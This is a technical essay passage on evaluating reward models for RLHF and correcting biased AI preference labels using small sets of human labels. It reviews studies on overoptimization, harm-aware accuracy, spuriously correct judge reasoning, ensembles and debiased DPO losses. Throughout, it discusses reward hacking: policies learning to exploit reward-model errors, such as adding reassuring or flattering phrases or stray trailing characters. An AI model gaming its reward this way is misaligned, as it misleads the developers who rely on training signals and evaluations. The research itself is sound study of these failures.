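Training moves the policy away from the kind of responses in the held-out pairs, so the reward model may be much less accurate on the policy's new responses. The distance depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N selection, no response can become more than N times as likely as it was before, because the policy still has to write it in one of N attempts. A response that the policy writes once in a million attempts will reach the user at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can turn the same response into the usual one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* measures the distance from the starting policy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for best-of-N is

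divergence = ln N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 8.4 for N = 12,500. Some reinforcement learning runs in the same study exceeded 150. The study estimated the reinforcement learning values differently, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is very large.

Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose two reward models each order 90% of held-out pairs correctly. The first makes its errors on scattered pairs that were nearly tied, so a policy trained with it has little to exploit. The second makes all its errors on pairs where the worse response ends with a reassuring phrase, because it adds 4 points to any response with that phrase. A policy trained with this model will learn to add the phrase to everything, much as Anthropic's overtrained policies told users that they were valued and cared for.

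The size of the score differences also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure it. A reward model might rank a policy's responses perfectly but score them all within a hundredth of a point of each other, which would give reinforcement learning almost no signal to learn from. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such a reward model makes training slow, however accurate it is.

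### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues went further and asked what each kind of scoring error does to a policy during training. They analyzed a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed list of responses to one prompt. In the simplest case, each response has its own weight, the policy picks responses in proportion to their weights, and training changes the logarithm of a weight at the rate

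rate = probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

A common response with a fairly good score can therefore gain weight much faster than a rare response with an excellent one. The researchers illustrated this with true rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.62. The best response then gains weight at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, the best response has become even rarer, and training nearly stops.

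Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, the rate for the best response is 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, and the rate for the mediocre one is slightly negative. Only the best response becomes more likely, so the error helps. Shang and colleagues proved that, if the best response is rare enough at the start, an accurate reward can delay the policy's progress by any amount of time relative to this mistaken one. They classify errors into five cases.

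| Error in the score | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad response |
| A bad response gets a middling score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Benign, unless it was the best response |
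| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre response gets a low score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The proof for the fourth case covers training of a fixed length, and the longer the training, the rarer the response must be for the proof to apply. An error on a rare response that is harmless in a short run may lead to reward hacking if training continues.

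The fifth case also has exceptions. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning to write it can make the best one more likely, and a low score would remove that benefit. Decent responses are often a step toward good ones, so the fifth case doesn't show that developers should penalize them.

The researchers tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each constraint met, and the other gave credit only for meeting both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, half credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When it met both about equally often, either reward usually worked. In some other cases with an easy and a hard constraint, though, the model learned both with half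 credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

### An accuracy measure that forgives some errors

Shang and colleagues derived harm-aware accuracy from this theory. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it also counts a pair as correct if the rejected response scores below the average of the policy's own responses to the same prompt. Suppose that average is 1.0, the chosen response scores 0.3 and the rejected one 0.6. The order is wrong, but the pair counts as correct because training would push the policy away from both responses. If the rejected response had scored 1.4, the pair would count as an error.

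To calculate this, a developer samples responses from the policy and scores them, which takes little compute compared with a training run. The developer can reuse the same samples to test every reward model.

The researchers trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model stood in for human judgment. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the best harm-aware score usually lost less of the possible improvement. But the rank correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A version that gave more weight to pairs the language model was likely to write did not consistently help. The results were similar with another dataset, another stand-in for human judgment, and a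 GPT model as the judge.

A reward model that scores all test responses below the policy's average would get 100% harm-aware accuracy, regardless of how it ranked them. The measure is therefore informative only if the test pairs include responses at least as good as the policy's own.

### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence that a reward model's accuracy predicts anything useful comes from best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one of several responses written by a language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of these, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. They also had a language model with 8 billion parameters write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and measured how well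 it scored when each of 113 reward models picked its answers. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on these tests, so they accounted for about three quarters of the variation in test scores between reward models.

The results were different with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores over nine tests. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. Reward models that scored poorly on the benchmark tended to produce worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 average of a comparable model trained directly on the preference pairs.

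Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had started from a different model than the policy had, or had been trained on different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. The policy started from Tulu 3 and some of the unsuccessful reward models from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though both derive from the same pretrained Llama model. Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not fix the problem, and other benchmarks also failed to predict the results.

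Malik and colleagues do not establish why a shared starting model matters. A reward model built from the policy's own starting model may score that policy's style of writing more reliably. They advise copying the data and training methods of a successful reward model and applying them to one's own starting model, instead of downloading the reward model with the highest score. This advice suits developers who use AI labels, because relabeling pairs from their own policy is inexpensive.

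### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Benchmark scores can also fail to reveal that a reward model will ruin a policy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. They picked two with nearly identical accuracy and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
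| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Unsound reasons among correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Unsound reasons among correct verdicts, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Unsound reasons among correct verdicts, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so a developer could not have told from the reward alone that one was failing. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

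The lower half of the table suggests an explanation. Lai and colleagues call a verdict spuriously correct if it names the right response but misses the reason that makes it better. In their illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practice more. The judge prefers the sympathetic response because it has a bulleted list. This counts as a success on a test pair, but during reinforcement learning the policy can earn the same reward with bulleted lists and no sympathy.

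A fidelity score combines the two requirements by measuring the share of all pairs on which the judge gives both the right verdict and a sound reason. Across seven judges, this score correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, correlations recalculated from the published averages for the other six policies rise to between 0.65 and 0.81 for accuracy and fall slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.92, for fidelity. Six policies are too few for a firm comparison, but accuracy looks much more useful on these figures than it did with RRM-32B included. Its main failure was that it did not predict RRM-32B's disastrous result.

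A more controlled result supports the importance of sound reasons. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct verdicts, and another to give correct verdicts with sound reasons. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks. The policy averaged 53.9 across eight tests before training, 57.6 after training with the first judge, and 59.7 after training with the second.

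The definition of a sound reason depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations after seeing the correct labels, and it also decided whether each judge's reasoning matched them. It is therefore unsurprising that Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates of unsound reasons, 1.6% to 5.6%, when it was the judge being tested. A judge could also have a valid reason that the reference leaves out. A reward model that outputs only a number gives no reasons to inspect, so a developer would have to use the counterfactual edits described in the previous section to look for the same problem.

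### Predictions for personal preferences

A benchmark might predict policy quality better if it tested the qualities developers want. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to personal preferences. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two accurate and helpful responses to one user's question, but only the chosen response covers the points that the user cares about. The researchers ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, and then by the quality of a small policy's responses when they used each model for best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning.

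| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-16 | Rank correlation with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. They compared only six reward models, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. They reply, correctly, that they measured each accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per topic, but this makes the accuracies more precise without adding to the six data points. Other measures, which give more weight to ranking the best models correctly, also favored the new benchmark.

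The comparison also favored the new benchmark. The policies answered its questions, and an AI judge scored the answers by the same lists of points that had defined the chosen responses. The older benchmarks had to predict results on questions they did not contain. Even with these advantages, the new benchmark's correlations were low.

### Validation loss and resistance to reward hacking

Held-out loss did not identify the safest reward model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* either. The researchers trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the pairs. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment.

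They then used each small model for best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With some of the models, the selected responses at first improved and later got worse by the larger model's scores, even as the small model's own scores kept rising. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not have this problem, while others with slightly lower losses did. This result shows that developers cannot use such small differences in loss to choose a model that will avoid the problem under heavy optimization, though larger differences may still be informative.

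Using all five models together worked better than trying to pick one. Scoring each response by the lowest of its five scores eliminated the decline in best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, preventing the decline also required a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably limited the policy's improvement.

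This method cannot remove a mistake that all five models share, such as a preference for length learned from the same AI labeler.

### The case for accuracy

Most of these findings are compatible with the view that accuracy matters. Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score a prerequisite for successful reinforcement learning, but not a guarantee. The worst reward models in their experiment produced worse policies. A reward model that orders pairs at random gives a policy no useful signal, and one that reverses most pairs rewards the worse responses.

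The weak correlations could also arise because researchers tend to compare reward models that are already fairly good. The seven judges in *R-Align*, for example, had accuracies between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. Random variation in training can easily hide the effects of differences that small, so accuracy may still matter over a wider range.

I find the defense convincing only up to a point.

After adjusting for length, the policy trained with the least accurate of the four summary reward models (66.4%) beat the baseline about as often as the policies trained with the other three. A reward model may therefore need only modest accuracy, at least for short summaries. High accuracy also did not prevent problems in the policy trained with RRM-32B. Accuracy is thus more useful for rejecting poor reward models than for choosing among good ones.

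### What training a policy costs and can miss

The direct test is to train a policy with each candidate reward model and compare the resulting policies, but this takes a lot of computing and sometimes human labor. The main experiment by Shang and colleagues took 156 training runs, even though their language models were small. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. Lee and colleagues also needed people to judge the policies, and collected about 18,000 ratings of about 6,000 responses.

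A trained policy can still make its reward model look better than it is. Lee and colleagues took four high-reward versions of each policy, used a language model to compare their responses with the baseline's, read about a dozen examples, and kept the best version. Malik and colleagues also reported the best version from each set of runs. Choosing the best version makes sense when the goal is a good policy, but it can hide whether more training with the same reward model would have damaged the policy. Lee and colleagues also removed stray periods and spaces from the ends of summaries before people saw them. They suspected that the policies had added these characters through reward hacking, but the raters could not take them into account.

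The people or AI systems that judge the final policy can share the reward model's biases. If they prefer longer answers, a policy that has only learned to write more will appear to have improved. The risk is greatest when the same AI system labels the training pairs and judges the policy, because answers that match its consistent preferences will get both a higher reward and a better final evaluation. An average score can also hide rare but serious failures, such as a wrong answer about February 2100 among hundreds of good summaries.

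A successful training run doesn't show that the reward model will work with another policy, other prompts or longer training. Researchers can also pause a run at intervals, sample pairs of responses from the current policy, and have people label a few hundred of them. This takes more work than measuring held-out accuracy but less than a full set of training runs. If the reward keeps rising while the reward model's accuracy on the new pairs falls, the policy has probably begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

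## Correcting AI labels with a small set of human labels

If an AI labeler and people judge the same few hundred pairs, developers can measure how often the labeler errs and in which direction, then adjust for those errors on pairs that no person has seen. Suppose the labeler chose the longer response and people chose the shorter on 15% of 500 random pairs, and the reverse happened on 7%. The labeler then chose the longer response 8 percentage points more often than people did, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. If it chose the longer response on 62% of 100,000 other pairs, people would probably have done so on about 54%.

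Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction since the 1970s, as Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Its recent form, prediction-powered inference, combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of cheap predictions. Developers can use it to estimate a reward model's accuracy, and they can use a version of it to train a reward model.

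### Estimating accuracy against humans

For each pair, let H be 1 if the reward model picks the same response as the human and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if it picks the same response as the AI labeler. The average of H is the model-human accuracy that the developer wants to know. The prediction-powered estimate of it is

estimate = λ × (average of A on the large AI-labeled set) + average of (H − λA) on the human-labeled pairs

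The first term uses the AI labels, and the second corrects them. The weight λ sets how much the AI labels count, and when λ is zero the estimate uses only human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the AI labeler is, as long as the human-labeled pairs are a random sample from the same population as the AI-labeled pairs.

Suppose the reward model matches the AI labeler on 85% of a very large set of pairs. People also label 500 of these pairs. On those 500, the labeler matches people on 78%, and the reward model matches the labeler on 85% and people on 72%. With a weight of λ = 1, the estimate of how often the reward model matches people across the full set is 85% minus the 13-point gap between 85% and 72%, or 72%. Any other weight gives the same estimate, because the reward model matches the labeler equally often on both sets. If it had matched the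 labeler on 88% of the 500 pairs and still matched people on 72%, those pairs would probably have been slightly easier than average, and a weight of 0.49 would have lowered the estimate to 70.5%.

The benefit of the AI labels is therefore a more precise estimate, and the precision depends on how closely A follows H. The agreement rates above determine all four combinations.

| | Model matches the human | Model does not match the human |
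|---|---|---|
| Model matches the labeler | 67.5% | 17.5% |
| Model does not match the labeler | 4.5% | 10.5% |

The covariance of H and A is 0.675 − 0.72 × 0.85 = 0.063, and the variance of A is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. When the AI-labeled set is very large, the best weight is the covariance divided by this variance, or 0.49. The table compares the standard errors.

| Weight on the AI labels | Standard error |
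|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 2.01 points |
| 0.49 (best weight) | 1.85 points |
| 1 | 2.02 points |

Giving the AI labels full weight is no better than ignoring them, because the labeler's errors add as much noise as its labels remove. The best weight cuts the variance by 15%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proves that this cut equals the squared correlation between the human and AI results, and also equals the share of human labels a developer can save without losing precision. Here, 423 human labels would give the same precision as 500 without the AI labels. At the $1.30 a pair that Banerjee and colleagues assumed, this would save about $100.

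A better labeler saves much more. The next table assumes a reward model that matches both the labeler and people on 85% of pairs.

| Labeler-human agreement | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 78% | 2% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 65% |
| 98% | 85% |

AI labels would save little human effort in validation at the agreement rates of 69% to 78% that Lee and colleagues measured. They are useful for this only when they closely match human judgment. The number of AI labels matters less, although the saving is halved if there are only as many AI-labeled pairs as human-labeled ones.

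The correction is still much safer than relying on AI labels alone. Gao and colleagues tested it on six sets of machine translations that already had human scores, hiding most of those scores and checking the estimates against them. When they used only scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. The same algebra applies to accuracy on preference pairs, although that is a different quantity.

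They also found that comparing two systems on the same inputs was almost always more precise than comparing them on different inputs. A developer choosing between two reward models should therefore score the same human-labeled pairs with both.

### Why pooling the labels does not correct them

The simplest way to use both kinds of label in training is to put them in one dataset. Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries. They had PaLM 2 L label the pairs in the human preference dataset, trained a reward model on the human and AI labels together, and used it to train a policy. Raters preferred that policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human feedback alone. In a direct comparison of the two policies, raters preferred the one trained on both kinds of label 48% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

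This null result is unsurprising, since the dataset already had about 92,000 human comparisons and the AI labels added no new pairs. It is weak evidence about what happens when human labels are scarce. Lee and colleagues suggested collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI feedback first and human feedback afterwards, but they tested neither.

A stronger reason to doubt pooling is that the AI labels can outnumber the human labels enough to outweigh them. Suppose that on pairs like the February one, people choose the short, correct answer 90% of the time and the AI labeler chooses it 40% of the time. In a pool of 10,000 AI labels and 500 human labels, only 42% of the labels favor the short answer. A reward model that fits the pool will still score the long, wrong answer higher.

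### Correcting the training loss

A corrected loss uses the human labels to measure the gap instead of outvoting the AI labels:

corrected loss = average loss with AI labels on the large set + average of (loss with the human label − loss with the AI label) on the human-labeled pairs

The AI labeler has to judge the human-labeled pairs too. If those pairs resemble the large set, the two averages that use AI labels cancel in expectation, which leaves the loss that human labels would have given. In the example, the AI labels favor the short, correct answer 40% of the time, and the measured gap between human and AI labels adds 50 percentage points. The reward model's target is therefore 90%, and its best margin in favor of that answer is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.

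Xia and colleagues developed this idea for direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO's loss has the same Bradley-Terry form, with a margin calculated from the policy's probabilities. Their method, DB-DPO, also allows the human-labeled responses to come from a different language model than the AI-labeled ones. It gives more weight to human-labeled pairs whose responses resemble those in the AI-labeled set.

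Their guarantee assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula with bounded rewards, that both datasets draw on the same kinds of prompts, and that the human-labeled data include every kind of response found in the AI-labeled data. Under further technical conditions, the bound on the policy's shortfall has three parts. The first shrinks as the number of AI labels grows. The second depends on the AI labeler's rate of disagreement with people divided by the number of human labels, so it is the same with 500 human labels and a 5% disagreement rate as with 2,200 human labels and a 22% rate. The third comes from errors in the weights.

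To test the method, they gave AI labelers a known bias: toward the first response for film reviews, toward length for summaries, and toward the labeler's own style for dialogue. In place of people, a sentiment model supplied the trusted labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table gives each policy's win rate against a fixed set of comparison texts, judged by the model that supplied the trusted labels.

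| Task | Labels pooled | Loss corrected | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between pooled labels and a full set of trusted ones. A GPT-6 model not used in the training also preferred the corrected policies, but by smaller margins (2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue). These results come from one trained policy per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

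A second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It has the AI judge compare new responses from the policy with those of a reference model, then uses the human-labeled pairs to correct the resulting win rate. On summaries, this raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when Claude Haiku 5.5 was the judge, but did not raise it when the GPT-6 model was. A variant that adds a term based only on the human labels did better with both judges. But the added term also halves the effective penalty for drifting from the reference model, which may explain part of the gain.

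### Experiments with image models

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same loss to image-generation models, this time with real human labels. Its main experiment used 5,000 image pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, keeping the human labels on 1,250 and having a Qwen model label the rest. The Qwen model's labels matched people's on about 83% of pairs, but it gave less weight to photographic realism than people did.

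About 20 people then compared images from the trained models without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model to one trained on pooled labels 57% of the time for visual quality and 54% for general preference. They preferred a model trained on all 5,000 human labels to the corrected one by 54% to 46%. On a second dataset, most of the gains on automatic measures were small enough to be noise. The labeler matched people on about 93% of pairs there, which left fewer mistakes to correct.

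The benefit also shrank when the labeler had learned from the same human labels that the correction used. It may have memorized those labels and so make few errors on the human-labeled pairs, which leaves little to correct even if the labeler is still wrong on other pairs. Developers who put some human-labeled pairs in the labeler's prompt as examples should therefore use different pairs for the correction.

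### A loss with no lower limit

The corrected loss makes memorization more dangerous. For a pair with margin m and AI label q, the Bradley-Terry loss is ln(1 + exp(m)) − qm. Replacing q with the human label z changes the loss by (q − z)m. The change is zero when the two labels agree. When the human chose the first response and the AI chose the second, the change is −m, which keeps falling at a constant rate as the margin grows.

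An ordinary loss on a hard label flattens out near zero, but the corrected loss can keep falling below zero if the network recognizes the individual pairs that the AI labeler got wrong and pushes their margins up indefinitely. Pham and colleagues show that their loss is equivalent to training on exaggerated labels. With 1,250 human labels among 5,000 pairs, a human-labeled pair that the AI got wrong has a target of 4 instead of 1. In practice, they put equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels in each batch, which lowers the target to 2, but this is still higher than any probability a margin can produce.

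The guarantees in both papers assume that scores are bounded, which rules out the problem in theory. In practice, developers have to enforce a bound. A corrected loss that falls far below zero is a sign of memorization.

### Accepting some bias

An unbiased correction is only as precise as the human labels allow. In the worked example, no number of extra AI labels could bring the standard error below 1.85 points. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that the same kind of limit applies to the gradient at each training step, and they accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Their method combines three gradients:

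gradient = a × (human labels, small set) + b × (AI labels, large set) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels, small set)

Setting a to 1 gives an unbiased correction. With a lower value, a share 1 − a of the labeler's bias remains. If B is the size of the labeler's bias in the gradient, n the number of human labels, and S the variance per pair that the AI labels cannot explain, then with a very large AI-labeled set the best choice is

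a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Suppose n is 100 and B² equals S/n. The best a is then 0.5, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased correction. With 1,000 human labels, S/n is a tenth as large and the best a rises to 0.91, so a developer with more human labels should accept less bias. Because B and S are unknown, the method estimates suitable weights during training.

Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training only the layer that produces the score. They treated the existing labels in a public dataset as human and left 1% to 10% of them unchanged. To simulate an AI labeler, they flipped some of the remaining labels at random. With 1% of the labels unchanged and 20% of the others flipped, their method reached 77% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the unchanged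 labels alone.

Random flips are an easy test because they do not favor any type of response. Another test used other reward models as labelers and kept 5% of the original labels.

| Labeler's agreement with the original labels | Original labels only | Pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
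| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

I would not rely on the size of these gains. The labeler in the last row was an untrained model whose choices were no better than guesses, yet using it still raised accuracy by five points. That improvement can't come from information about preferences, so something else in the method, such as an effect on the optimizer, may also contribute to the gains in the other rows. In another experiment, with 5% of the labels kept and 10% flipped, ABC-Align reached only about 68%, which is hard to reconcile with 77% under harder conditions. The theory of the trade-off is sound, but the experiments need repeating with real human labels and a labeler whose biases are known.

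### Using human checks to steer the labeler

Skywork-Reward-V2 used human labels to improve the AI labels and left the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues began with eight rounds on about a million pairs. In each round, they trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on pairs that people had verified. They then searched the unverified data for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or predicted correctly with low confidence. They fetched up to eight similar pairs for each error and four for a correct prediction made with 60% confidence. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

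The second stage supplied most of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset and needed no further human work. The team kept a pair if its existing label agreed with the current reward model, and otherwise had the language models judge it again. They also checked pairs with a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

In the first round, filtering new pairs with human annotators raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1, which could be chance. Including human-verified examples in the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them out.

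How carefully the humans labeled also mattered. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine, and AI assistants for checking facts and code, they improved it by 3.2 points. A small set of human labels may therefore help much more if annotators spend longer on each one.

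These reward models have strong results on seven benchmarks, which is better practical evidence than there is so far for the debiased losses. But nothing guarantees that the remaining errors are small or unbiased. If the language models and both reward models favor the same style, pairs mislabeled for that reason pass every check. Liu and colleagues report that fully automatic labeling was not satisfactory, though they could not afford to test the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at scale. Current models may need less human guidance.

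The two approaches also need different human labels. Searching for pairs that the reward model gets wrong is a good way to find mistakes, but those pairs are not a random sample, so they would overstate the labeler's average error. A developer who wants to both steer the labeler and correct the loss needs a separate random sample, or a record of how likely each pair was to be chosen.

### When the correction fails

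**The human labels come from different data.** Suppose the AI-labeled set is half chat and half math, and the labeler favors long answers by 4 points in chat and 20 in math, an average of 12. If 450 of the 500 human-labeled pairs are chat, the measured bias will be only 5.6 points. Giving each math pair nine times the weight of a chat pair restores the correct average, but the estimate then relies heavily on 50 math pairs and is about as precise as one from 180 pairs drawn at random from the AI-labeled set. If the human-labeled set contains no math, weighting can't correct the estimate.

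Xia and colleagues estimated their weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources of pairs. On summaries, the weights improved the win rate by only about half a point, which is within the margin of error, so their experiments do not show how well weighting works when the sources differ greatly. Through a correction, the reward model also learns any factual mistakes that the annotators share.

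**There are too few human labels.** In the February example, people chose the short answer 50 points more often than the labeler did. Suppose only the person chose the short answer on 52% of pairs, and only the labeler did on 2%. In roughly a quarter of samples of 20 human-labeled pairs, the measured gap would be 60 points or more. Adding that gap to the labeler's 40% gives a target of at least 100%, for which no finite margin is best.

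Xia and colleagues varied the share of trusted labels on summaries. With trusted labels for 5% of the pool (about 740 pairs), the correction beat pooling by 2.4 points when scored by the model that supplied the labels, but by only 0.4 when scored by the independent judge. With 10%, the gains were 5.5 and 2.2 points. Small samples also make an estimate's precision harder to judge. Gao and colleagues found that the standard test for corrected estimates can give too many false positives when human labels are few. They recommend a permutation test, which recalculates the result many times with randomly reversed signs.

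**A small human-labeled sample can miss rare errors.** If 0.1% of AI labels contain a particular serious error, a dataset of 26 million pairs has 26,000 of them. A random sample of 500 pairs has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the correction leaves all 26,000 in place. If the sample contains one, the correction estimates the error rate at 0.2%, twice the true rate.

The same number of human labels will find more such errors if developers can guess where they are. Suppose a set of 100,000 pairs contains 100 of these errors, all among the 2,000 pairs where the labeler changed its choice when the responses swapped places. A random 250 of those 2,000 would contain about 12 errors. To keep the overall estimate unbiased, developers count each of these 250 as 8 pairs in the correction, and each of another 250 drawn at random from the remaining 98,000 as 392.

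This works only for errors that leave a visible sign. For example, swapping the order of the responses would not expose a labeler's false belief about leap years, so someone who knows the rule has to write test pairs about century years.
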